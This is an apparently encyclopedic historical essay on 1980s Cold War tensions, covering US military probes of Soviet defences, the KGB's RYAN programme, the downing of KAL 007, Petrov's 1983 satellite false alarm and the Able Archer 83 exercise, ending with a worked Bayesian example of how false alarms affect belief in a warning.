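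The flights tried to set off Soviet radars to test how the Soviet Union would respond to an apparent attack. The fleet instead tried to reach its position undetected, which tested whether the Soviet Union would miss a real attack. The exercise also tested a suspicion among some American admirals that Moscow was reading the Navy's coded messages. They were right. John Walker, a former sailor, had been passing cipher material to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, since 1967.

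The exercise exposed a weakness in Soviet ocean surveillance, not in the satellites and radars that watched for ballistic missiles. But a 1983 American intelligence estimate reported that Soviet planners counted aircraft carriers as an important nuclear reserve, so a carrier group that could arrive unseen still added to the threat of a surprise attack.

The details come mostly from Gregory Vistica's book *Fall from Glory* (1996). Fischer thinks Vistica had first-hand sources but corrects his claim that the ships entered Soviet waters. Fischer writes that Soviet forces "apparently" failed to detect or challenge the ships early on. He is right to be careful, because the Americans would have had trouble telling whether Soviet officers had missed the fleet or had found it and decided not to react.

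### The Pacific exercise and Zelenny island, 1983

The Soviet Union ran similar tests. On 30 September and 1 October 1982, eight Soviet Backfire bombers flew simulated cruise-missile attacks on the carriers *Enterprise* and *Midway* near the Aleutian Islands. Backfires had never before come within striking distance of American carriers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Soviet bombers ran mock attack on fleet* (1982).

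Both carriers returned to the North Pacific in spring 1983 in a force of 40 ships that included three carrier battle groups. At one point the force sailed within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka Peninsula and Petropavlovsk, the only Soviet naval base with direct access to the open ocean. American submarines and aircraft practised hunting in the protected waters where the Soviet Navy kept many of its missile submarines. In a popular history, Raffensperger writes that the carriers flew aircraft round the clock to make the Soviet Union keep its eastern air bases on constant alert.

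During the exercise, at least six aircraft from *Midway* and *Enterprise* made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on Zelenny, a small island in the Kuril chain that Japan also claims. Moscow protested that American planes had flown 32 kilometres into its airspace several times and stayed for up to 20 minutes. The planning staff of the Joint Chiefs admitted internally that carrier aircraft "probably did pass over" the islands. The State Department still rejected the protest, because the United States did not recognise Zelenny as Soviet territory. The Soviet chargé d'affaires replied that Washington would be responsible for the consequences if American aircraft did this again.

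The date is uncertain. Fischer gives 6 April in one work and about 4 April in the other, while the National Security Archive dates the protest to 3 April, before either date. On 6 April the State Department reported that two Soviet aircraft had flown over Nunivak Island in Alaska, which it called the first such flight by a Soviet bomber since 1969. The flight may have been retaliation.

It is also unclear whether anyone in Washington ordered the overflight. Raffensperger says that the Navy later insisted it was an accident. The journalist Seymour Hersh, whose book on flight 007 is Fischer's main source for the exercise, wrote that the Navy never publicly acknowledged the overflight or its error. A mock bombing run suggests planning, but the planned run may have been meant to stop short of the island.

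No Soviet fighter caught the intruders. According to the space and aviation writer James Oberg, fog had grounded the nearest interceptors, and those based farther away could not carry enough fuel. They had lacked extra tanks since 1976, when the air force removed them after a pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25. The head of the US Navy told Congress that the Soviet forces on Kamchatka were "as naked as a jaybird there, and they know it". The Soviets probably did know it, which gave them reason to react sooner to the next intruder.

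### The probes and the origin of RYAN

RYAN, named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, was the Soviet watch for a Western first strike. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, described the task to his officers in May 1981, three months after the American flights began. Fischer suggests that the flights may have prompted RYAN.

The KGB and Soviet military intelligence had never mounted such a large joint watch in peacetime. Yet in early 1981 Reagan's policies had barely taken shape, and Soviet leaders still hoped that his hostile speeches were left over from the election campaign. Fischer concludes that they must have been reacting to more than words. The timing of the flights fits this conclusion, and he thinks the flights and naval exercises together exposed gaps in technical warning, which Moscow then tried to fill with spies.

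Fischer also cites Reagan officials who connected RYAN with the probes when they first heard about RYAN. But that report also comes from Schweizer's book, so both the main description of the flights and the testimony about their effect come from one author's interviews. Officials who had set out to frighten Moscow also had a motive to believe they had succeeded.

Fischer calls the coincidence in time clear but the causal link only possible. He assumes that Moscow recognised that the American operations were partly tit for tat, and that it drew no firm conclusion about American intentions. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and became the best-known source on RYAN, said he had no first-hand knowledge of why Soviet leaders ordered it.

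Documents published since Fischer wrote show that Andropov's warnings to the KGB began sooner after the first flights than was previously known. In a speech of 25 March 1981, released by the National Security Archive, he told KGB officers "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", only about six weeks after those flights. Andropov could have known about them by then, but Soviet officers had had little time to recognise a pattern in flights that came at irregular intervals. The North Atlantic exercise, which exposed some of the worst gaps, took place after both speeches. It may have influenced the instructions that the KGB sent abroad in November 1981, but it cannot have caused the original decision.

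Andropov's fear also predated the flights. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalled talking to a gloomy Andropov in February 1980, while Jimmy Carter was still president. Andropov described nuclear war as a real possibility. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* cites Andropov's official report on the KGB's work in 1980, which presented the timely detection of an attack as the agency's principal activity. The report covered the year before the flights began, though Andropov signed it in March 1981, so recent events could have influenced it.

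In the passages of the March speech that the National Security Archive quotes, Andropov blamed a Western arms race and Western intelligence operations and did not mention American aircraft at the border. In its February 1983 instructions making RYAN more urgent, Moscow pointed to another cause, the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. The KGB calculated that these could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes, whereas missiles launched from the United States left about 20 minutes to react.

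The probes may well have strengthened Andropov's existing fear of a surprise attack, but the evidence does not show that they created it. The KGB would probably have looked for signs of an attack even without the probes.

### How RYAN worked, and how far it had got

KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some developing countries received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. A February 1983 cable told station chiefs to organise a continual watch with their entire operational staff, and listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to watch the government and counter-intelligence bodies that would be involved in a nuclear war and report on them at least once every two weeks.

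Some of the signs, such as activity at missile depots, were sensible, but others were not. Moscow expected the price of blood to rise before a war and told its London station to monitor payments to donors, although British donors are unpaid. The London officers also had to visit meat-packing plants to look for mass slaughter of cattle. Fischer traces such ideas to 1941, when Stalin distrusted his spies' warnings of a German attack and his military intelligence chief proposed watching the price of mutton, reasoning that an army preparing for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and ordered no winter preparations.

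Simon Miles, who worked in archives across the former Warsaw Pact, argues that this picture of an alarmed and active intelligence service is incomplete. He found that Soviet officials saw RYAN mainly as a long research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. The KGB ran it from a research institute rather than an operational department. Its staff were still arguing over which signs to include and how to weight them, and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

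Many of the people involved had little faith in the system. Wolf called the work a waste of time, and Gordievsky said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American computers often mistook geese or forest fires for a Soviet attack, and he saw no reason to trust a Soviet system more.

Miles asked whether RYAN convinced Soviet leaders in late 1983 that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike. His findings make that much less likely. They are less relevant to Fischer's question of whether the flights prompted RYAN, because Andropov could have started the program in response to the flights even if it took years to work. Miles does weaken Fischer's argument from timing by suggesting that RYAN may have officially begun only in May 1982, more than a year after the first flights, when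 the heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services met to plan their cooperation.

The National Security Archive disagrees with Miles about how serious the alarm was. It points out that, in the same October talks, Kryuchkov said some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. The two accounts are compatible, because the KGB had started to collect signs of war before it had agreed how to assess them. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that RYAN material went into the daily briefing books of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. If so, Soviet leaders were receiving worrying reports without a reliable way to discount the harmless ones.

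Both sides also cite a conversation of July 1981 in which Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. Miles takes this as evidence that Andropov understood American restraint. The National Security Archive emphasises that he ended with "Maybe I am wrong", and concludes that he thought an attack at least possible. Andropov's words suggest that he was worried but considered war unlikely, and he might still have wanted an early warning service.

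How he would have responded to a warning is a separate question. According to the February 1983 cable, warning would gain time for "retaliatory measures". Because the cable called for warning at a very early stage, Fischer suspects that these measures meant destroying the Pershings before the United States could fire them. Miles found no sign that Soviet leaders considered a pre-emptive strike that autumn.

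In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet talk of war was mostly propaganda. They had noticed that Moscow, which used to call Western exercises and reconnaissance hostile, now called them preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. But they had not compared Soviet actions in detail with American ones, and Fischer says that the agencies as a whole did not know about the flights. This secrecy defeated part of the programme's purpose, because the United States was provoking the Soviet Union to see how it would react but had not told the analysts who had to interpret the reaction.

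### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter fired two missiles at a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air-defence crews had tracked the airliner for more than an hour as it crossed Kamchatka, left Soviet airspace and re-entered it over Sakhalin Island. The order to fire came when it was about to leave a second time. Although the airliner was not part of a probe, American aircraft had crossed Soviet-held territory in the same region five months earlier, and that intrusion may have made Soviet officers readier to shoot.

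Some evidence suggests that American incursions had put Soviet air defence on edge before it shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983. Hersh reported that Soviet air defence went on alert after the Zelenny overflight in April and remained on alert through the spring and summer, and that some senior officers were reprimanded, transferred or dismissed. Oberg described the commander at Sokol air base on Sakhalin as "trigger-happy" after the overflight. Fischer's secret article cites a Soviet source, apparently a military intelligence officer, who called the shooting an honest but serious mistake. He blamed the anxiety caused by American incursions during the fleet exercise, though he could give no details of those incursions.

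According to the article, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft found in Soviet airspace and threatened to dismiss commanders who refused. Such an order lowers the alarm threshold, because an officer could lose his post for letting an intruder escape but could defend firing on a harmless aircraft by saying he had obeyed orders.

The evidence for the order is weaker than the story suggests. Fischer's corroboration is a Soviet pamphlet that he thinks the KGB produced as disinformation. The pamphlet mentions two legal changes that closed the border to intruders. The first dates from November 1982, before the Zelenny overflight, so the overflight cannot explain it. The second came in May 1983. In 1991 a Soviet journalist reported that a new law after the overflight had allowed local commanders to destroy any intruding aircraft. Fischer observes that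 if the journalist was right, the shootdown resulted more from policy and less from nervousness.

Other causes could have produced the same result. Soviet officers said they had mistaken the airliner for an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane that regularly flew a similar route, and US intelligence soon concluded that they probably had not known it was civilian. Several accounts say that the air defences failed to stop the aircraft over Kamchatka because important radars were broken, and that commanders panicked when it reached Sakhalin. Gordievsky heard that eight of the region's eleven radars were not working, though Oberg doubts that broken radars explain what happened.

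The overflight is well established, because the Joint Chiefs' staff privately conceded it. The evidence for the alert and the punishments is Hersh's reporting, which the unnamed Soviet officer partly supports. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that these led to the decision on Sakhalin, since the same regional air defences had failed to stop intruders in April and were about to let another escape. The case for a link to the shooting is also stronger for the Zelenny overflight than for the flights that turned back at the border, which none of these accounts connects with it.

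Soviet leaders treated the Korean airliner as a probe. In December 1983 the Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo in a secret memorandum that American intelligence had sent it into Soviet airspace to gather data on air defences in the Far East. If Moscow shot it down, they wrote, Washington planned to use the deaths for propaganda. Both institutions were protecting themselves, and they advised against admitting that Soviet divers had recovered the flight recorders, because the tapes tended to support the American account. But they were writing in private, and American forces had been testing Soviet defences for almost three years, so their suspicion may have been sincere. Five years after the shooting, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, asked his American counterpart why the United States had used a Korean airliner as a spy plane.

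## The September 1983 satellite alarm and the Able Archer exercise

Less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, Soviet satellites gave warning of an American missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow where officers checked the satellites' data. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded and his equipment showed a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

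The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning. Satellites that detected the launch might double that. Nine Oko satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from highly elliptical orbits.

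### Sunlight on high clouds

The satellite on duty that night, Cosmos 1382, was approaching the highest point of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. From there the United States appeared as a thin line at the edge of the Earth. Soviet designers had chosen this shallow angle because the long path through the air would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground.

Forden and colleagues worked out where the satellite was pointed when the alarm sounded. A straight line from Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have met the sun if extended into space. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so closely that clouds acted as mirrors and sent a much stronger beam toward the sensor. Very high clouds also had less air above them to absorb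 the light. Each cloud that reflected sunlight this way could look like the hot exhaust of another missile.

The three authors call this a guess because they inferred the clouds and had no record of them. A later Soviet change supports their explanation. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began to keep one warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic so that it could see the American missile fields from two very different angles, since a reflection that dazzled one satellite would not dazzle the other.

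A semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983. If that is right, the equinox cannot explain the alarm, but the date may be a mistake. On either date, nobody had provoked the system, whether by probing it or as a side effect of an American launch.

### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov believed that the United States would begin a nuclear war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles. He also doubted the equipment, which he knew well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

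Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which Petrov trusted more, showed nothing unusual. This could have helped him only later in the alarm, because the radars could not have detected real missiles for the first several minutes. Miles writes that Petrov made his decision immediately.

He could use his other two reasons from the first minute. Five missiles would be a strange way to start a war, and unfinished software could easily produce false launches, so the display was much easier to explain as an error than as an attack. If it had shown 500 missiles, only his doubts about the system would have suggested an error.

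Petrov's distrust of Oko helped him reach the right answer, which suggests that it is not always dangerous for staff to lose trust in a warning system. He doubted it because he knew its weaknesses, whereas a crew that has sat through many false alarms may dismiss the next one from habit, without knowing whether anything is wrong with the equipment. Petrov's kind of doubt is better founded but still risky. If the United States had really fired five missiles, perhaps to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger strike, he would probably have dismissed them for the same reasons. Once the second viewing angle was available, an officer who still distrusted the system as Petrov had would have been relying on out-of-date information.

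Investigators later examined Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted to blame human error so that nobody had to admit the state had rushed a flawed system into service. Officers who heard about this had a reason to pass the next alarm to their superiors without comment.

### What the alarm could have led to

Pavel Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), praises Petrov but rejects the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. An alarm of several launches went up the chain of command automatically. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. If none had, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made the missile forces ready to retaliate. Podvig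 says the missiles would have stayed in their silos until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Others, including Blair, describe a more dangerous posture. The National Security Archive (2025) has published a CIA study based on secret Warsaw Pact writings, which the Archive interprets as showing that launch on warning was Soviet doctrine. The study also describes "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". But military writings about how to fight a war are a poor guide to how a command system would respond to one unconfirmed satellite alarm, and Podvig's description of the procedure is more specific. Even so, a preliminary command could have been dangerous if American intelligence had noticed Soviet missile forces preparing to fire.

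Miles argues that Soviet commanders were not living in fear of a surprise attack, because the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement straight away and fearful commanders would have challenged it. Petrov's own recollections suggest a less relaxed night, in which the General Staff seems to have been telephoning him for more information. Miles also weakens his argument by saying that the episode shows how little confidence Soviet leaders had in their own technology. Commanders may have accepted that the alarm was false because they did not expect an attack or because they did not trust the satellites, and the episode does not show which.

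### The scenario and the dates of Able Archer 83

NATO held its Able Archer exercise every autumn at the end of a longer series called Autumn Forge. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages and make decisions without moving armies. NATO used it to practise the change from conventional war to chemical and nuclear war.

*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) includes a summary of the 1983 exercise by NATO's military headquarters. In the scenario, Orange, which stood for the Soviet bloc, attacked Blue, which stood for NATO. The fictional war began several days before the staff started to play it out. The table lists the scenario alongside Soviet actions that Western intelligence reported.

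| November 1983 | In the exercise | Soviet forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Earliest start date that any source gives | Fighter-bomber units in East Germany go on alert |
| 4 | Orange attacks in the written scenario | Most flights stop |
| 6 | Orange uses chemical weapons in the written scenario | |
| 7 | Staff begin to play; NATO's commander asks for political guidance on nuclear use | Holiday for the anniversary of the 1917 revolution |
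| 8 | He asks to use a few nuclear weapons and receives approval | |
| 9 | First simulated nuclear strikes | The alert ends, on one account |
| 10 | He receives approval for more strikes | Last day of the halt in flights |
| 11 | Second simulated strikes; the exercise ends | |

NATO's summary and the US Air Force's report, written a few weeks after the event, date the exercise to 7–11 November. A British intelligence report of March 1984 gives 2–11 November, and the American general Leonard Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November. The earlier start dates may include the period before the staff began to play, when NATO sent messages that moved its forces on paper toward a war footing.

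The difference in dates affects how one interprets the Soviet response. Soviet air units in East Germany had gone on alert by the evening of 2 November, five days before the staff began to play. They may have been reacting to NATO's early messages or to an exercise they knew was coming, or taking precautions for the holiday. In *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017), an exchange of letters in the journal *Survival*, Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, defends the longer dates partly because the General Staff ordered the alert on 2 November. His dating assumes that the alert was a response to the exercise, which is one of the points in dispute.

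### What changed in 1983

According to the British report, NATO substantially changed the procedures and message formats it used to move from conventional to nuclear war. Headquarters also sent more messages to subordinate units. Earlier exercises had begun with NATO's forces already at General Alert, the highest stage, but in 1983 the messages took them there step by step from normal readiness.

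Soviet listeners could recognise the older exercises partly because they began unrealistically. The new version followed the order in which a government preparing for war would raise its readiness. The new formats also made the traffic harder to compare with recordings from earlier years.

It is less clear that Soviet listeners lost track of what NATO was doing. Miles cites Geli Batenin of the General Staff, who said his colleagues monitored an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, said much the same. Their confidence may have been misplaced, but it suggests that the new formats did not cause a panic.

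Jones points to other features that might have alarmed Soviet observers. Staff moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one, some wearing helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. Air Force participants repeatedly called B-52 missions "strikes", although the bombers had a conventional role. The Air Force's report described this as an obvious slip of the tongue but raised concern about who might overhear it. About 19,000 American soldiers had also flown to Europe for Autumn Forge, most of them on flights that kept radio silence. The airlift made the season look more like preparation for war, but it was hardly new, since the main exercise that used it was, by the Army's count, the fifteenth of its kind.

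Other changes made the exercise milder. According to NATO's summary, it contained less nuclear play than in previous years because the scenario began at a low level of crisis. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said that he had arranged for the president, the vice president and the military chiefs to stay out of it so that Moscow could see it was a drill. He said he had agreed the change with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. Miles accepts McFarlane's account, but Weinberger did not remember the change, and NATO's historian says that no national leader was ever due to take part.

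Jones and Barrass also disagree about whether any troops took part. Jones cites an American sergeant who recalled moving Pershing missile launchers into the woods around Ulm and two other German towns. Barrass replies that the sergeant gave no date and may have been describing one of the smaller drills that nuclear units held all year. The missiles were the older Pershing 1A, which had a range of at most 740 kilometres and could not have reached Moscow from West Germany.

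### The Soviet alert and Perroots's advice

Perroots was head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe at the time. He wrote down what he knew in a January 1989 memorandum, when he was about to retire as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) reproduces the memorandum with some passages blacked out.

On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read a National Security Agency report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since at least 19:00 Greenwich time on 2 November. Command posts had to keep enlarged teams on duty around the clock. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to fly without its radar-jamming pods because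 of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts thought this meant the crews were loading a set of weapons they had never loaded before, and that the weapons were intended for war.

General Billy Minter, commander of US Air Forces in Europe, asked Perroots whether he should raise the real alert level of his aircraft. Perroots told him that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise and that the evidence did not justify raising it. Minter left the alert level unchanged, and the Soviet units returned to normal within days.

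A second National Security Agency report, issued on 2 December, said that the chief of the Soviet air forces had put all units of another formation, the 4th Air Army, on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". This information had not been available at the time because its source was so secret. Perroots wrote that the two reports together gave a much more ominous picture, and that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known all this in November.

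Better information might therefore have led to a worse decision. Bases including Ramstein, the American headquarters in West Germany, were already simulating the preparation of aircraft for combat. If Minter had ordered real preparations, Soviet observers would have found it very hard to tell the two apart, and the exercise would have begun to look like the deception that some in Moscow were watching for. Two CIA officials who replied to Perroots warned that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with serious consequences, unless Washington could supply a wider assessment in time.

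Perroots explained at length why the Americans missed so much. Soviet units facing central Europe had secretly stopped flying, but the halt coincided with a weekend and then the holiday on 7 November, so analysts always had an innocent explanation for it. They raised a warning only around 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise to another time of year, because its overlap with the holiday created "a warning problem that can never be solved".

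### The case that the fear was real

His memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. Its staff read hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and finished their report in February 1990. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published most of the report after a 12-year effort to have it released.

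The board found that the Soviet response was "unparalleled in scale". Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in previous exercises. All other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. The board concluded that Soviet leaders were "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack. It said the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger".

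The board devoted much of its report to criticizing the intelligence agencies' estimate of May 1984. In that estimate, analysts argued that Moscow clearly did not think a NATO attack was possible, since it had alerted only selected air units. The board objected that the analysts had never specified what precautions they would expect to see if Moscow did fear an attack. Without that standard, they could explain each Soviet step as routine, and almost no evidence could count against the estimate. This criticism is sound whether or not Moscow actually feared an attack.

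British officials reached a similar view much earlier. By March 1984 British intelligence had reviewed what some of its officers called an unprecedented Soviet reaction. Margaret Thatcher then told ministers to consider how to remove the danger that Moscow would misunderstand a Western move and overreact.

In February 1984, Colonel Levadov reviewed NATO's exercises of the past year in *Military Thought*, then a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff. He wrote that their scale and realism made it difficult to distinguish training from preparation for large-scale aggression. Sergei Akhromeyev, a deputy head of the General Staff in 1983, told an American journalist in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer by name. He did remember Autumn Forge and Reforger, the exercise that used the airlift, and called them the most dangerous. He felt no immediate threat of war but thought the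 United States might one day start one. Soviet officials who said they had never heard of Able Archer may therefore have known the events under another name.

### The case that leaders did not expect an attack

Miles starts with the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. In September 1983 East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the coming exercises would run much as in earlier years, but with 250,000 troops instead of 410,000. Czechoslovak military intelligence reviewed Autumn Forge afterwards and wrote little more than a page on Able Archer.

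Another East German document shows advance knowledge of the scenario and stresses that its escalation to nuclear war did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because its title refers to the forthcoming Wintex/Cimex 83, a related exercise that NATO held in March. Miles says that it covers both exercises, but if it was written before March, it could not have taken account of the radio traffic and troop movements of November.

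His argument about the Soviet leadership is stronger. A pre-emptive strike would have had to involve the Politburo, whose members would have heard of any credible sign of attack. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. It held none over Able Archer, and its next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov was seriously ill, so advisers might have met at his bedside, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to Andropov and sat on the Politburo, said the exercise never came up.

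Senior officers gave similar accounts after the Cold War. Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but said there was never a war scare. Viktor Esin, later chief of staff of the missile forces, said commanders knew NATO was only exercising. They may have preferred to remember themselves as calm. But their accounts are consistent, even though they had worked in different institutions and spoke to different interviewers over many years.

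Miles also dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the simulated nuclear strikes began, and argues that frightened leaders would not have relaxed just when a real strike was most likely. But according to the board, the halt in flights continued through 10 November. Halting flights and arming aircraft are separate measures, so the two dates could both be right, though the board's date makes the relaxation look less complete.

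### What the witnesses were able to see

Gordievsky, Britain's spy in the KGB, is the most famous witness for the view that Soviet fear was real, but he saw none of the military events. He reported that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, which gave the start of a countdown to nuclear attack as one possible explanation. Nobody has produced the telegram, and KGB officers who were then in Washington do not recall it. Gordievsky knew nothing of the Soviet air alert, as Perroots twice pointed out, so his testimony cannot confirm the intercepts, although it is independent of them.

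Perroots and the board knew what orders Soviet air units had received, but an intercepted order to arm aircraft does not show why a commander gave it. The board had to infer the motive without access to Soviet archives, and it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. Parts of its report remain secret. Jones expects them to contain further evidence of danger, while Barrass, who studied the subject while on the Joint Intelligence Committee, thinks the deletions mainly protect sources.

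The East German and Czechoslovak files that Miles uses have the opposite gap. They show what Moscow's allies believed and what Moscow chose to tell them, but they are unlikely to record why a Soviet air marshal ordered his units to prepare nuclear weapons. The archives that might explain the order are still largely closed. NATO's participants saw even less, because they were running the exercise rather than reading intercepts. When NATO's historian interviewed several of them in 2006, none remembered an unusual Soviet reaction.

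Both sides of the debate cite Rainer Rupp, an East German spy who worked at NATO headquarters. During the exercise, he reported that NATO was not preparing for war. In 2015, however, he told an interviewer that the Soviet side had been completely convinced Able Archer was cover for a real strike. His original report deserves more weight because it was based on what he saw at NATO, while his later statement relied on what he heard about Moscow, where he was not present.

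American intelligence may have missed part of the Soviet response. Perroots had called the claim that the United States would have detected a real alert "whistling through the graveyard". The CIA officials who answered him wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone to a comparable state of alert. Miles cites a Soviet officer who said that some intercontinental missile bases did raise their readiness and practise launches, though they never came near the level required for war. Commanders told personnel there that the reason was the November holiday. The Americans may have thought the change too small to count, or they may not have seen it.

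Most of the evidence fits a middle position, in which Soviet air commanders in central Europe took unusual precautions, probably including some with nuclear weapons, while the political leadership neither expected an attack nor discussed striking first. A careful air force might take such precautions against a small risk. They could still have led to an escalation that no leader in Moscow intended, which is why Perroots's advice to Minter mattered.

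### The deleted pages

The State Department first published the Perroots memorandum in February 2021, in a 15-page appendix to its official history of American foreign relations. The appendix also contained the CIA's reply, a note on McFarlane's recollections and long extracts from the board's report. The National Security Archive then asked for a copy of the original memorandum, but the CIA refused. A federal judge upheld the refusal because the CIA had not been properly involved in the disclosure, and an appeals court agreed in 2024.

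In 2025 the State Department reissued the volume without the appendix, although neither court had told it to remove anything. When The Washington Post asked about the deletion, an official cited the rulings and said that the department "was not required to provide public notice". According to the Post, this was the first known case of the department removing declassified documents from a published volume of the series. The Archive put the pages back online on 14 November 2025.

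The deletion does not affect the memorandum's accuracy, and the legal history is enough to explain it. The reissued volume still contains the British description of the new message formats. But without the appendix, the official history no longer includes the only detailed account by the officer who gave the advice, or the CIA's objections to it.

### An annual exercise compared with a secret probe

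Any alarm that Able Archer caused in Moscow was incidental. Warsaw Pact intelligence had followed the 1980 and 1981 exercises and knew roughly what to expect. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, therefore asks how severe a test the exercise was. He suggests that Petrov's alarm, which nobody expected, may reveal more about stability in a crisis. A secret probe would also have no published name, no schedule and no series of earlier examples, so the Politburo's calm in November 1983 is weak evidence that it would have stayed calm during one.

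A familiar exercise can arouse suspicion too, because it would be a good disguise for an attack. The Soviet Union used exercises as cover when it moved troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Weinberger recalled becoming alarmed at a North Korean manoeuvre that everybody knew was annual, because if it turned out to be an attack, the United States would already have lost five days.

A state could also hide a probe inside an annual exercise by changing one element, such as a message format, and recording how the rival's listeners and forces responded. The rival would struggle to tell this from an ordinary revision of procedures. According to the available documents, NATO changed its 1983 exercise to practice new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

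If NATO had been probing, it would have misjudged the result. For several days its analysts saw a Soviet air force that seemed to be on holiday. The report that the 4th Air Army had prepared nuclear weapons came three weeks after the exercise ended. A probing state might likewise record the radars that switched on at once but miss more dangerous preparations at the airfields behind them. It could then conclude that the probe was safe and repeat it.

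## How false alarms change belief in a warning, research since 1984

When an alarm sounds, a warning officer has to judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is a way to calculate this from how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, how likely a real attack is to set off an alarm, and how likely an alarm is when there is no attack. A rival's probes raise the last of these chances. Psychologists have studied how people respond as false alarms accumulate, and risk analysts have tried to calculate how often a false alarm could lead to war. Most of this work concerns accidental alarms, but it can be extended to probes.

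### Bayes' rule and a worked example

In words, the chance that an alarm is true equals the share of all alarms that real attacks cause. In symbols,

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

where the vertical bar means "given". Statisticians call P(attack) the prior, because it describes what an observer believes before taking the alarm into account.

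The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a real attack sets off an alarm with probability 0.99, and that the probability of a false alarm in an hour without an attack is 0.0001, or roughly one false alarm a year. Also suppose that the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million in peacetime and one in a thousand during a grave crisis.

| Situation | Chance of an attack | Chance of an alarm without an attack | Chance that an alarm is true |
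|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | about 1% |
| Crisis | 0.001 | 0.0001 | about 91% |
| Crisis with frequent probes | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 50% |

In a million crisis hours there would be 1,000 attacks, and 990 of them would set off alarms. The other 999,000 hours would produce about 100 false alarms. So 990 of about 1,090 alarms, or 91%, would be true. In peacetime, almost all alarms from the same equipment are false, even though its error rates are the same.

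In the last row, probing has raised the false-alarm probability tenfold. At these rates, that would take only about eight probes a year that set off an alarm. There are then about 1,000 false alarms for every 990 true ones, so an alarm in a crisis is about as likely to be false as true.

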